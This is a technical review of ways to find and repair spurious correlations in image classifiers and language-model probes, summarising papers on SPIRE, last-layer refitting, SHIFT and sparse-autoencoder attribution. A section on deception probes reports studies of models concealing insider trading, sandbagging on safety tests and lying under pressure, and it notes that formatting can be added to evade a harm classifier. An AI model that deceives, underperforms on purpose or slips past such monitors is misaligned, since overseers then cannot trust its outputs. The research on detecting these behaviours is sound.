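| Contents | Original photographs | Edited copies added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | None | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 40 with the person covered, 40 with a racket pasted in | 90 |
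| Person only | 10 | 40 with the racket covered, 40 with a person pasted in | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | None | 90 |

SPIRE mixes different edits so that the network can't use the edits themselves to predict rackets. It covers objects with grey boxes, and if it covered only people, every grey box would appear in a photograph with a racket. The network could then learn to use grey boxes to predict rackets. In the table, 40 photographs with a grey box contain a racket and 40 don't, and the split is the same for photographs with pasted objects.

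Rackets are rare in the real collection, so balancing all four groups would take a huge number of edited photographs. SPIRE instead starts from photographs with both objects and makes δ copies without the person and δ copies without the racket. Write B for the number of photographs with both objects, R for those with only a racket, P for those with only a person and N for those with neither. SPIRE chooses δ so that

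B / (B + P + δ) = (R + δ) / (R + N + δ)

The left side is the share of photographs with a person that also contain a racket, and the right side is the same share for photographs without a person. With the earlier counts per 10,000 photographs (297, 3, 5,103 and 4,597), δ is about 252. Before the repair, 5.5% of photographs with a person contained a racket, compared with 0.07% of those without. After it, both shares were 5.3%.

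Plumb and colleagues tested the repaired models on unedited photographs wherever they had enough. The table below gives average precision on ordinary test data and on data weighted so that the spurious object is equally common in both classes. The last two columns show how much the repair reduced the gaps in recall and in false-positive rate between images with and without the spurious object, averaged over levels of recall.

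| Task | Average precision, ordinary | Average precision, balanced | Recall gap | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rackets | 93.9 → 92.9 | 79.9 → 80.5 | −31% | −25% |
| 29 object pairs | 64.1 → 63.7 | 46.2 → 47.3 | −14% | −28% |
| Runway or street | 95.0 → 92.8 | 48.9 → 83.2 | −82% | −76% |
| Skin lesions | 78.3 → 78.8 | 71.0 → 76.4 | −21% | −39% |

For rackets, the gain in balanced average precision is smaller than its standard deviation over eight trials (1.3). The gap in false positives between photographs with and without people is more informative. Accuracy on racket-free photographs improved at most levels of recall, both with and without a person, which suggests that the gap didn't shrink because the detector got worse on photographs without people. If false positives fell by the same fraction as the gap, the detector would make 19 or 20 per 10,000 photographs instead of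 26.

The runway task shows a much larger effect. The classifier had to tell photographs of runways from those of streets, and hiding the aeroplanes changed its prediction for half of the runway photographs. SPIRE added an aeroplane to every photograph without one and removed the aeroplanes from the others, because no small edit turns a street into a runway.

SPIRE normally needs the outline of every object. One variant edits the network's internal representation of the photograph instead of the pixels, so it needs only a label for whether a person is present. This variant reduced the racket detector's false-positive gap by 45%, more than the ordinary version did, but reduced the recall gap by only 9%.

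### Refitting the last layer

A neural network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers have extracted. Deep Feature Reweighting, introduced by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaces only those weights. It suits a team that already has a trained network and can label a few hundred examples by group. The steps are:

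1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Take held-out examples with group labels. Keep the whole of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
3. Run these examples through the network and save the features that enter the last layer.
4. Discard the last layer and fit a logistic regression to the saved features, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.
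5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten random draws and average the weights.

Removing a spurious feature can only work if the network has also learned the genuine ones. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting water birds and land birds onto water or land backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds had the matching background. The network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. Even a network that had never seen a mismatched background reached 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the ordinary images. This network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

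However, refitting could not recover the genuine feature well when it was much harder to learn than a simple spurious feature that predicted the training label perfectly. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that a network can also learn a useful feature and discard it before the last layer. They refit on features selected from all layers and report better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

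On four standard tests, Deep Feature Reweighting came within about 3 points of Group DRO with far fewer group labels:

| Data | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

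Part of this gain probably comes from a change of threshold. Balancing the groups also balances the classes, so if positives are rare in the original data, the refitted classifier flags more inputs of every kind. Seo and Han's rescaling achieved a similar gain on CelebA without refitting. As with UNMASK's repair, the lower average on CivilComments suggests more false positives.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports accuracy for each group, which shows how false positives change. The table shows these figures converted to error rates, with water birds and malignant lesions as the positive classes.

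| Group | Type of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on water | False positive | 13.5% | 8.7% |
| Land bird on land | False positive | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Water bird on land | Missed | 27.1% | 7.5% |
| Water bird on water | Missed | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Benign lesion, no patch | False positive | 5.7% | 22.3% |
| Benign lesion, patch | False positive | 0% | 4.2% |
| Malignant lesion, no patch | Missed | 35.6% | 14.2% |
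| Malignant lesion, patch added | Missed | 35.0% | 1.4% |

On the bird images, refitting clearly reduced reliance on the background, since the two false-positive rates moved much closer together. But it would raise the overall false-positive rate on images like the training data from about 1% to almost 5%, because 95% of the land birds in those images are on land.

On the skin lesions, false positives rose in both groups, and on the full test set they more than quadrupled. Before the refit, the network missed malignant lesions about equally often with and without a patch, so the patch probably didn't cause most of those misses. A more likely reason is that only 12% of the training images were malignant, which made the network less likely to flag any lesion. Half of the 240 images available for refitting were malignant. Le and colleagues did not compare the two versions at equal recall, so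 their results don't show whether the refitted network separates the classes better. Anyone who uses this method to reduce false positives should choose a new threshold afterwards, on data with realistic class proportions.

Refitting also can't separate features that the earlier layers have mixed together. On the skin data, it set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, including the weights on some features that responded mainly to patches. But one of the remaining features responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one.

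### Choosing images by how strongly they show the feature

The main drawback of Deep Feature Reweighting is that it needs group labels. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with a score for how strongly an image shows the spurious features of its class. The method starts with a network trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input, because people find the internal features of such networks easier to interpret. For each class, it selects the five features that contribute most to the class score, which is a simple form of attribution. People then judge whether each feature belongs to the object by looking at heatmaps and the images that activate the feature most. Across the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, they judged 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious.

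The spuriosity of image x in class c is the average standardised activation of the spurious features:

spuriosity(x) = (1/|S|) × Σ over i in S of ( rᵢ(x) − μᵢ ) / σᵢ

S is the set of spurious features for the class, rᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Suppose two features for the class "otter" respond to water, with means of 2 and 4 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. A photograph with activations of 3 and 5 scores (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 and probably shows a lot of water. Photographs of otters on dry land rank lowest.

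Moayeri and colleagues then retrained the last layers of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes with a spurious feature. Before retraining, the networks were much more accurate on the highest-ranked images than on the lowest-ranked ones. Retraining narrowed this gap by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap, so the choice of images mattered. The rankings also apply to other networks, since 89 models tended to have large gaps on the same classes.

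Low-ranked images mainly teach a network to recognise objects without their usual surroundings, which reduces false negatives. To reduce false positives, an engineer would need negative examples in which the spurious feature is prominent. The engineer can use the rankings to find these too, although Moayeri and colleagues did not test them for this purpose. In the class "car wheel", the highest-ranked photographs show most of a car, and models were 54 points less accurate on them than on the lowest-ranked ones. Many of the errors on the highest-ranked photographs are probably false positives for one of ImageNet's car classes. The engineer should check the labels before training on such images, because in classes like this the highest-ranked photographs often show another object more prominently than the labelled one.

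## Detectors that read a language model's internal activations

A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recomputes at every layer. Developers can train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, on these activations to detect things like harmful requests or dishonest answers. A probe uses activations that the language model has already computed, so it doesn't need a second language model, unlike guard models that screen a prompt's text.

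With h as the activation vector, a linear probe computes

score = w · h + c

and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. The weights w and the constant c come from labelled examples, so a probe can learn a spurious feature as easily as any other classifier. High accuracy is weak evidence that it has found the right concept, since probes on untrained copies of BERT could also classify film reviews.

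Attribution is easy to compute for a linear probe, because each coordinate of the activation vector h contributes its weight times its value to the score. However, ranking the coordinates by contribution doesn't help find spurious features, because a single coordinate rarely corresponds to anything a person can name.

### Attribution over latents

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation vector as a sum of learned directions:

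h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is the direction of one latent, and fᵢ is how active that latent is. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both ε and the size of the fᵢ, so only a few latents are active at a time. People name a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with 64 times as many latents as activation coordinates for the small language model Pythia-70M. Even so, ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

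Putting this sum into the probe's formula gives each latent a contribution of fᵢ × (w · vᵢ). As an example with invented numbers, suppose a probe classifies biographies as those of nurses (the positive class) or professors, with a threshold of zero, and receives the biography of a female professor.

| Latent | Activation f | w · v | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female pronouns | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
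| University posts | 2 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Hospital wards | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Everything else | | | −0.5 |
| Score | | | 0.5 |

The professor becomes a false positive. Switching off the pronoun latent by subtracting its part of the sum from h lowers the score to −1.9 and corrects the error.

This calculation is exact for latents at the layer where the probe reads. A latent in an earlier layer affects the probe through everything in between, and measuring its effect exactly takes one run of the model per latent. The usual shortcut multiplies activation by gradient. If m is the output of interest, such as the probe's loss on an example, then

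effect of switching off latent i ≈ −fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every latent at once. The estimate is inaccurate where the output has levelled off, as the plain gradient is on ordinary inputs. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most latents but too low in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients instead, taking the slope at ten points between the latent's activation and zero.

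The activation has to be in the formula because the gradient alone also picks out latents that could change the output but weren't active. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) make this point about chat models that misbehave in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They used average activations instead of zero as the baseline, and compared attribution between good and bad answers to the same prompt. They also ranked latents by how much their activations differed between the misbehaving model and a normal one, but the top 100 by attribution included more latents that changed the behaviour when turned up or down.

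### SHIFT: switching off latents by hand

Marks and colleagues used latent attribution to repair a probe with a severe spurious correlation. Their data came from a collection of professional biographies, and the training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

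1. Estimate each latent's effect on the probe's loss over the training biographies and keep those above a cutoff. This left 67 latents.
2. Have a person judge whether each one is relevant to the task, by looking at the texts where it is most active and the words it makes the language model more likely to produce. The researchers rejected 55, including latents that promote female-associated language.
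3. Switch off the rejected latents.
4. Optionally, refit the probe on the same biased biographies with those latents still off.

The gender column below gives the share of predictions that match the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% is ideal. The concept bottleneck is an existing method that classifies a text only by its similarity to a list of named concepts.

| Probe | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
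|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT, before refitting | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, after refitting | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT matched the average accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data, although it never used a biography of a female professor or a male nurse. The paper reports no false-positive rates, but one can estimate them because the four test groups are the same size. With "nurse" as the positive class, the original probe flagged about three quarters of the female professors. After SHIFT and refitting, it flagged either 7% or 11% of them, depending on whether female professors or male nurses were the group it classified least accurately. However, average error on male professors and female nurses, the groups that fit the stereotype, rose slightly,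 from under 1% to about 5%.

Human judgement selected latents at least as well as a method that used gender labels. The researchers used the labels to find the 55 latents that contributed most to predicting gender, and switched those off. Average accuracy was the same as with SHIFT before refitting, but accuracy on the worst group was lower (62.9%). The researchers also tried SHIFT on individual neurons, but gave up because hardly any were interpretable.

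### Deleting the words instead

The biographies are an easy test. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data, then training a probe on layer 1 of the same language model, gives 93.7% accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2% on the worst group. This matches SHIFT's result and doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. With one other model, a probe on the word embeddings alone reaches 92.7% after the same deletion, so the task requires little of a language model beyond its word embeddings.

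Much of SHIFT's effect also came from individual words. Ten of the 55 rejected latents are directly after the embedding layer, before the model has combined any words. Switching off only those ten gives 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group, close to the result for all 55 before refitting. Switching off the other 45 gives 84% and 58.5%.

Some details of the comparison favor SHIFT. The deletion method reaches only 86.5% on layer 4, the layer SHIFT's probe reads. If layer 1 was chosen based on accuracy on the balanced set, that choice relied on labels that SHIFT doesn't use.

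A member of the SHIFT team replied that deletion requires knowing about the correlation beforehand, whereas inspecting latents can reveal it. That advantage is real but may not matter much here, because someone who looked through the false positives would find them full of female professors and would hardly need latents to suspect gender. Marks himself has written elsewhere that he isn't sure interpretability helps to discover such correlations. He puts more weight on using it to remove a known correlation when nobody can collect examples that break it. Word deletion doesn't need such examples either, so a convincing test of SHIFT would involve a spurious feature that can't be removed by deleting a list of words. Marks concedes that the deletion result makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder cases.

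### Finding shortcuts in the training data

Latents could be the best way to discover a shortcut whether or not switching them off repairs it. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary note that Anthropic published in 2024, argues for using latents for discovery. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers, mostly on synthetic data, to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. Some classifiers used raw activations and others used latents.

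In the latent-based classifiers, one latent with a large negative weight was active on instructions about academic formatting. Prompts with such instructions were usually harmless in the training data, so the classifiers learned to score them as less likely to be harmful. The latent was active in 10% to 15% of prompts across three of the synthetic datasets. This shortcut mainly causes classifiers to miss harmful prompts that contain formatting instructions, and someone could add such instructions deliberately to evade detection. It could also raise the scores of harmless prompts without the instructions, but most prompts lack them, so their absence is weak evidence of harm. The classifier trained on raw activations had the same flaw, but nobody could have found it by inspecting that classifier's weights.

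Removing the latent and retraining lowered performance on all but two of the synthetic test sets and made no difference on a set called "human". Bricken and colleagues take this as a sign that several of the datasets share the spurious correlation. As with the start times in network traffic, we can't tell from these scores whether the repair worked. Testing that would require harmful prompts with academic formatting and a count of harmless prompts flagged before and after the repair.

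The note does contain one false positive that latents avoided. A classifier on raw activations changed its verdict on a harmless question about pneumonia when the question was in text-message shorthand, while the latent-based classifier continued to pass it. On prompts translated into other languages and encodings, the latent-based classifier had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative, so guessing gives 0.5.)

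Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested such advantages on 113 datasets and confirmed few of them. In one task, a single latent distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. It worked because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers first found this shortcut through latents, then found it with an ordinary probe as well. They ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it scored highest on punctuation, a check that requires only a probe and some text.

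Both latents and ordinary probes also revealed wrong labels in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many sentences that were labeled grammatical but that the classifiers marked as ungrammatical really were ungrammatical, so they would be wrongly counted as false positives if "ungrammatical" were the positive class. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels.

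Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to repair probes, but they measured AUC rather than false positives. They took eight-latent probes that did badly on altered test data, had OpenAI's o1 rank the latents by relevance, and dropped the least relevant. Cutting eight latents to one raised AUC on the altered data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, but they judged that a third task needed all eight. These gains were small compared with the drop the altered data had caused, so spurious latents were not the main problem. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room", and the altered data was in French. The best latent was relevant to the task but too narrow, because it was active on the English phrase but not at all on the French one. Its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64.

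A probe built on latents can also be less accurate to begin with. Such probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of the datasets when both used only the last token of each text. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text, as in the Anthropic note, raised this to 19.6% on a subset of 60 datasets, but it fell to 8.7% against a stronger ordinary probe that also used the whole text. A developer who wants accuracy can train an ordinary probe for the detector and use latents only to inspect it.

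Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found latents useful for spotting a spurious feature in their training data. They were training probes to recognise harmful requests, using harmful and harmless prompts from different public collections. One of the latents that best separated the two classes was active on question marks, because all the questions were harmless and all the harmful prompts were instructions. A probe that learned this difference would be too likely to flag harmless instructions, and heatmaps of those false positives would not highlight a question mark, because they have none. The team evened out such differences in format before training. They doubt they would have noticed this one with linear probes alone, though they accept that the punctuation example shows simpler methods can work. They did not report false-positive rates with and without the cleaning,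 so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Rankings that mislead

Attribution methods rank latents, and three papers from late 2026 show how much the ranking depends on the method. Most of their measurements concern the language model's own output, so they apply only partly to probes.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that tells true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B, Google's open model, when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked latents by how closely their directions line up with the probe's weights, and separately by the gradient of the model's True-or-False answer. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents. The researchers then removed sets of 16 latents and measured how often the model's answer changed and how far the probe's reading moved, as a fraction of its original value.

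| Latents removed | Model's answer changed | Shift in probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient for the model's answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues focus mainly on the first column of results and conclude that alignment with a probe poorly predicts what the model uses. The second column matters more for someone debugging the probe's false positives, because a latent can cause a false positive by moving the probe's reading even if the model doesn't use it. In this column too, alignment alone did much worse than alignment combined with activation. This is partly because the researchers chose the combined set to reproduce the probe's reading. It is also because a latent can line up well with the probe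 and contribute nothing if it isn't active, as the hospital-ward latent above illustrates.

They also report a problem with logistic regression, the most common kind of probe. They trained several versions that differed only in how strongly training penalized large weights, and all had training accuracy of at least 98%. Of the 30 latents with the largest weights in the version with no penalty, 23 were still in the top 30 under the mildest penalty, 18 under a stronger one and only 4 under the strongest. An attribution list therefore describes one trained probe, and developers have to recompute it after any retraining.

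Rankings based on correlations are less reliable still. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, fitted linear probes that predict a language model's answer from a latent's activity, then switched single latents off to see what happened. Gradient attribution got the direction of the change right in 91% to 97% of cases across four models. The probes got it right in 17% to 35%. (A prediction of no change counted as wrong, which is why the figure can be so far below half.)

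One possible cause is that when two latents are active together, a probe may give credit to one that the model doesn't use, much as conditional SHAP gave credit to unused columns in malware data. Another cause was that many latents were active only at earlier tokens, while the probes used the last one. Guo and colleagues also found that gradient attribution predicted the effect of modest changes well, but when they pushed latents to five times their highest observed activation, most predictions were off by more than half the size of the real effect.

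Even a latent with a large, real effect may be an accident of how the autoencoder was trained. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several autoencoders on each of ten language models, changing only the random seed, and ranked latents by how much removing them hurt the model's predictions. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no counterpart in an autoencoder trained with a different seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

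They trace this to a single direction that accounts for over 93% of the variance in those models' activations. An autoencoder can reconstruct this direction, u, in many ways. To produce 10u, for example, it can use one latent that contributes 10u, or two that contribute 5u + 5s and 5u − 5s, where s is an arbitrary direction that cancels out. Removing either of the two leaves the other's s term uncancelled and disrupts the model, so both look important. Another training run will produce a different s, so a person judging these latents would be trying to interpret an arbitrary choice.

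An autoencoder that penalises the total size of its activations avoids this, because the single latent incurs a smaller penalty. (With directions of length one and s at right angles to u, the activations add up to 10 in the first case and about 14 in the second.) SHIFT used such autoencoders, and Delisle and Tan found that 95% to 100% of the autoencoders' top latents recurred in every model tested. The two Gemma 2 models were also largely unaffected with other autoencoder designs. For an affected autoencoder, it helps to exclude from the ranking any latent that points even slightly along the dominant direction. This removed less than 4% of latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 then recurred.

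### Deception probes and honest answers

Deception probes would be a much harder test for these methods than classifiers of nurses and professors, because no list of words defines a lie. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes for Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B on simple examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, then tested them on situations such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test. Their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when the threshold was set to give a 1% false-positive rate on chat unrelated to deception.

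If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about 10 of every 11 flags at that threshold would be false. The choice of unrelated chat also matters. The researchers acknowledge that the probe sometimes reacts to the topic of deception rather than an intention to deceive, and ordinary chat rarely raises that topic. The number of false positives a repair could remove therefore depends on how often honest responses discuss deception in real use.

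Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, examined how such probes fail. The standard training method pairs the same true statement with two instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases by the model's activations. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. It answered truthfully when asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

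The researchers suspect that the probe detects departures from what the role calls for, so an honest answer looks deceptive when it comes from a spokesperson who is supposed to lie. Results on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, fit this explanation. On its questions about known facts, the standard probe had an AUC of 0.374 with Gemma-2-9B, which means it gave honest answers higher deception scores than dishonest ones more often than not.

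Their remedy is to change the training instructions, which doesn't involve attribution. Across the 2,000 probes they trained, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the training facts did. A pair of instructions about lying under pressure raised AUC on the MASK questions from 0.374 to 0.697. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because reversing the standard probe's verdicts would have given 0.626. Across ten datasets, average AUC rose from 0.689 to 0.721 with the best single pair, and to 0.797 with the best pair for each dataset. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose those pairs using the test data. When they chose a pair on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other, it was the best pair in 45% of cases.

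Natarajan and colleagues describe the MASK result as a substantial reduction in false positives. AUC alone doesn't show that, because it covers all thresholds and an operator uses only one. They give no false-positive rates at a fixed recall. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contain information that separates honest answers from deceptive ones. Some of that information may again be shortcuts within each dataset.

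No published study appears to have used attribution to repair a deception probe and then measured its false positives. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) addresses the related problem of making these probes work on data unlike their training data. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could rank latents by how much they contribute to the standard probe's score on honest answers it flags as deceptive, have people reject the latents that represent fiction or role-play, and refit the probe. The honest answers in MASK would make a good challenge set because the model gave each one despite having a reason to lie.

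## Comparing repair methods on image classifiers

Studies that introduce a repair usually use their own data and comparison methods, so gains are hard to compare across studies. Delzer and Bender tested five repairs on the same biased image classifiers. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which refits the last layer on balanced groups, and Group DRO are common baselines that use no explanations. The other three, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), come from research on explaining classifiers.

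### Eight images in the smallest group

The study used five image collections:

| Data | Positive class | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (computer-generated) | Bright square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling face | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer in tissue | Tint, which differs between two hospitals |
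| Follicles | Growing follicle in a rat ovary | Size of the follicle |

Follicles is a real dataset of 1,507 images, and 82% of them fit the pattern that growing follicles are large and the rest small. For the other four, Delzer and Bender built two training sets of 800 images each:

| Group | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, feature absent | 392 | 200 |
| Negative, feature present | 8 | 200 |
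| Positive, feature absent | 8 | 392 |
| Positive, feature present | 392 | 8 |

In the symmetric version, the feature correlates with the positive class, so false positives arise in one tiny group and false negatives in the other. In the asymmetric version, the feature correlates with the negative class, and the only tiny group consists of positives. The 200 validation images had the same proportions, so each tiny group had two images. The test sets were much larger, except for Follicles.

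Ordinary validation accuracy did not reveal the problem. On symmetric Squares, the unrepaired network scored 97.5% on the validation images but 1.8% on the worst group of test images.

### How the repairs work

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods treat the spurious feature as a direction v in one layer's activations. One way to find v is to subtract the average activation of images without the feature from the average of images with it. All the images come from one class, so differences between classes don't affect v.

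P-ClArC sets every image to the same value along that direction. If v has length one and z is the average activation of images without the feature, it replaces each activation a with

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, one for the watermark and one for the mouth, and v is (1, 0). With z = (1, 3), an activation of (5, 2) becomes (1, 2), which removes the watermark and leaves the mouth unchanged. If an unrepresentative sample gives v = (0.8, 0.6) instead, the result is roughly (2.9, 0.4), which leaves some of the watermark and erases most of the mouth. Delzer and Bender then retrained the layers that follow the projection.

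RR-ClArC, introduced in *From Hope to Safety* (2023), keeps the activations and adds an attribution penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (∇f · v)²

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's activations. If the output rises by 3 for each unit along v, the penalty is 9λ. The penalty applies to a direction, not a region of the image, so it can cover features such as tint that no mask could mark.

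Group DRO gives each group a weight that grows while the group's loss is high, then minimises the weighted loss. It can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n images. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 images and 0.05 for a group of 392.

CFKD adds new training images. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, introduced it after heatmaps of a follicle detector had failed to show what the detector relied on. Images edited to change the prediction showed that it was size. In Delzer and Bender's version, the steps are:

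1. Train an image generator on the biased training set.
2. Use it to edit each image, with as small a change as possible, until the classifier changes its decision. Make four such edits per image.
3. Ask a teacher, ideally a human expert, whether the true class has changed too.
4. If it has not, add the edited image to the training data with its original label. Discard the others.
5. Retrain the classifier's last layer on the larger set.

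For example, the generator might make the watermark on an unsmiling face bolder until the classifier predicts a smile. The teacher still labels the face as unsmiling, so the picture is a manufactured false positive, and the method adds it to the training data as a negative example with the watermark. Nobody has to name the watermark or label any groups.

### Results with true group labels

The table gives average accuracy over the four groups, with worst-group accuracy in brackets, both in percent. DFR, Group DRO and the ClArC methods received the true group labels. The last row averages the nine results.

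| Data | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 (1.8) | 52.1 (4.8) | 61.3 (50.3) | 78.6 (37.3) | 79.6 (53.6) | 94.5 (88.3) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 (12.0) | 73.9 (50.0) | 77.1 (58.8) | 85.2 (63.0) | 92.4 (81.0) | 91.5 (78.0) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 (7.3) | 57.5 (34.1) | 56.3 (4.8) | 65.9 (27.6) | 68.7 (32.6) | 79.6 (51.2) |
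| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 (1.0) | 58.2 (1.5) | 64.0 (42.7) | 65.6 (14.3) | 80.5 (65.4) | 86.6 (84.4) |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 (38.2) | 73.1 (35.8) | 73.0 (39.4) | 74.4 (38.8) | 74.5 (55.8) | 79.1 (52.1) |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 (40.6) | 76.9 (41.8) | 77.2 (43.0) | 77.1 (55.8) | 78.6 (66.1) | 87.2 (67.9) |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 (9.2) | 63.2 (23.0) | 72.6 (53.9) | 72.1 (62.6) | 81.3 (68.7) | 78.7 (45.9) |
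| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |
| Follicles | 72.5 (48.1) | 82.7 (70.8) | 79.2 (66.7) | 76.6 (66.7) | 79.8 (66.7) | 83.9 (66.7) |
| Mean | 64.7 (22.3) | 68.8 (35.8) | 71.3 (48.4) | 75.2 (47.9) | 78.9 (60.5) | 84.1 (63.4) |

The explanation-based methods generally did better. CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets and came second on two more. P-ClArC had higher average accuracy than Group DRO, but their mean accuracies on the worst group were almost equal.

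CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The edited tissue images looked plausible to them, but they would have needed a pathologist to judge whether an edit had added or removed cancer.

Both baselines were tested under unfavourable conditions. DFR works best on held-out images, but on every dataset except Follicles it had to reuse 32 training images. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group, it came second. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had mostly memorised the eight images. It does far better with more data. *SAGE* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% for Group DRO on the standard version of CelebA, compared with 39.4% and 43.0% here. The table is therefore little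 help in choosing a method when the smallest group has hundreds of images.

### Which errors changed

Delzer and Bender don't report false positives, but their average and worst-group accuracies limit how high the false-positive rate could be. For asymmetric Smiling before repair, an average accuracy of 59.4% means that the error rates of the four groups add up to 162.4 points. The worst group, almost certainly smiling faces with a bold watermark, accounts for 99.0 of these. The other three groups share the remaining 63.4, so the false-positive rate, averaged over the two negative groups, was at most 31.7%.

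The next table shows this reasoning applied to CFKD on all the asymmetric datasets, assuming the smallest group was also the worst before the repair.

| Data | Recall on positives with the feature | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 12% → at least 78% | At most 20% | At most 17% |
| Smiling | 1% → at least 84% | At most 32% | 11% to 16% |
| Blond | 41% → 68% | At most 18% | At most 10% |
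| Camelyon17 | 42% → at least 36% | At most 20% | At most 49% |

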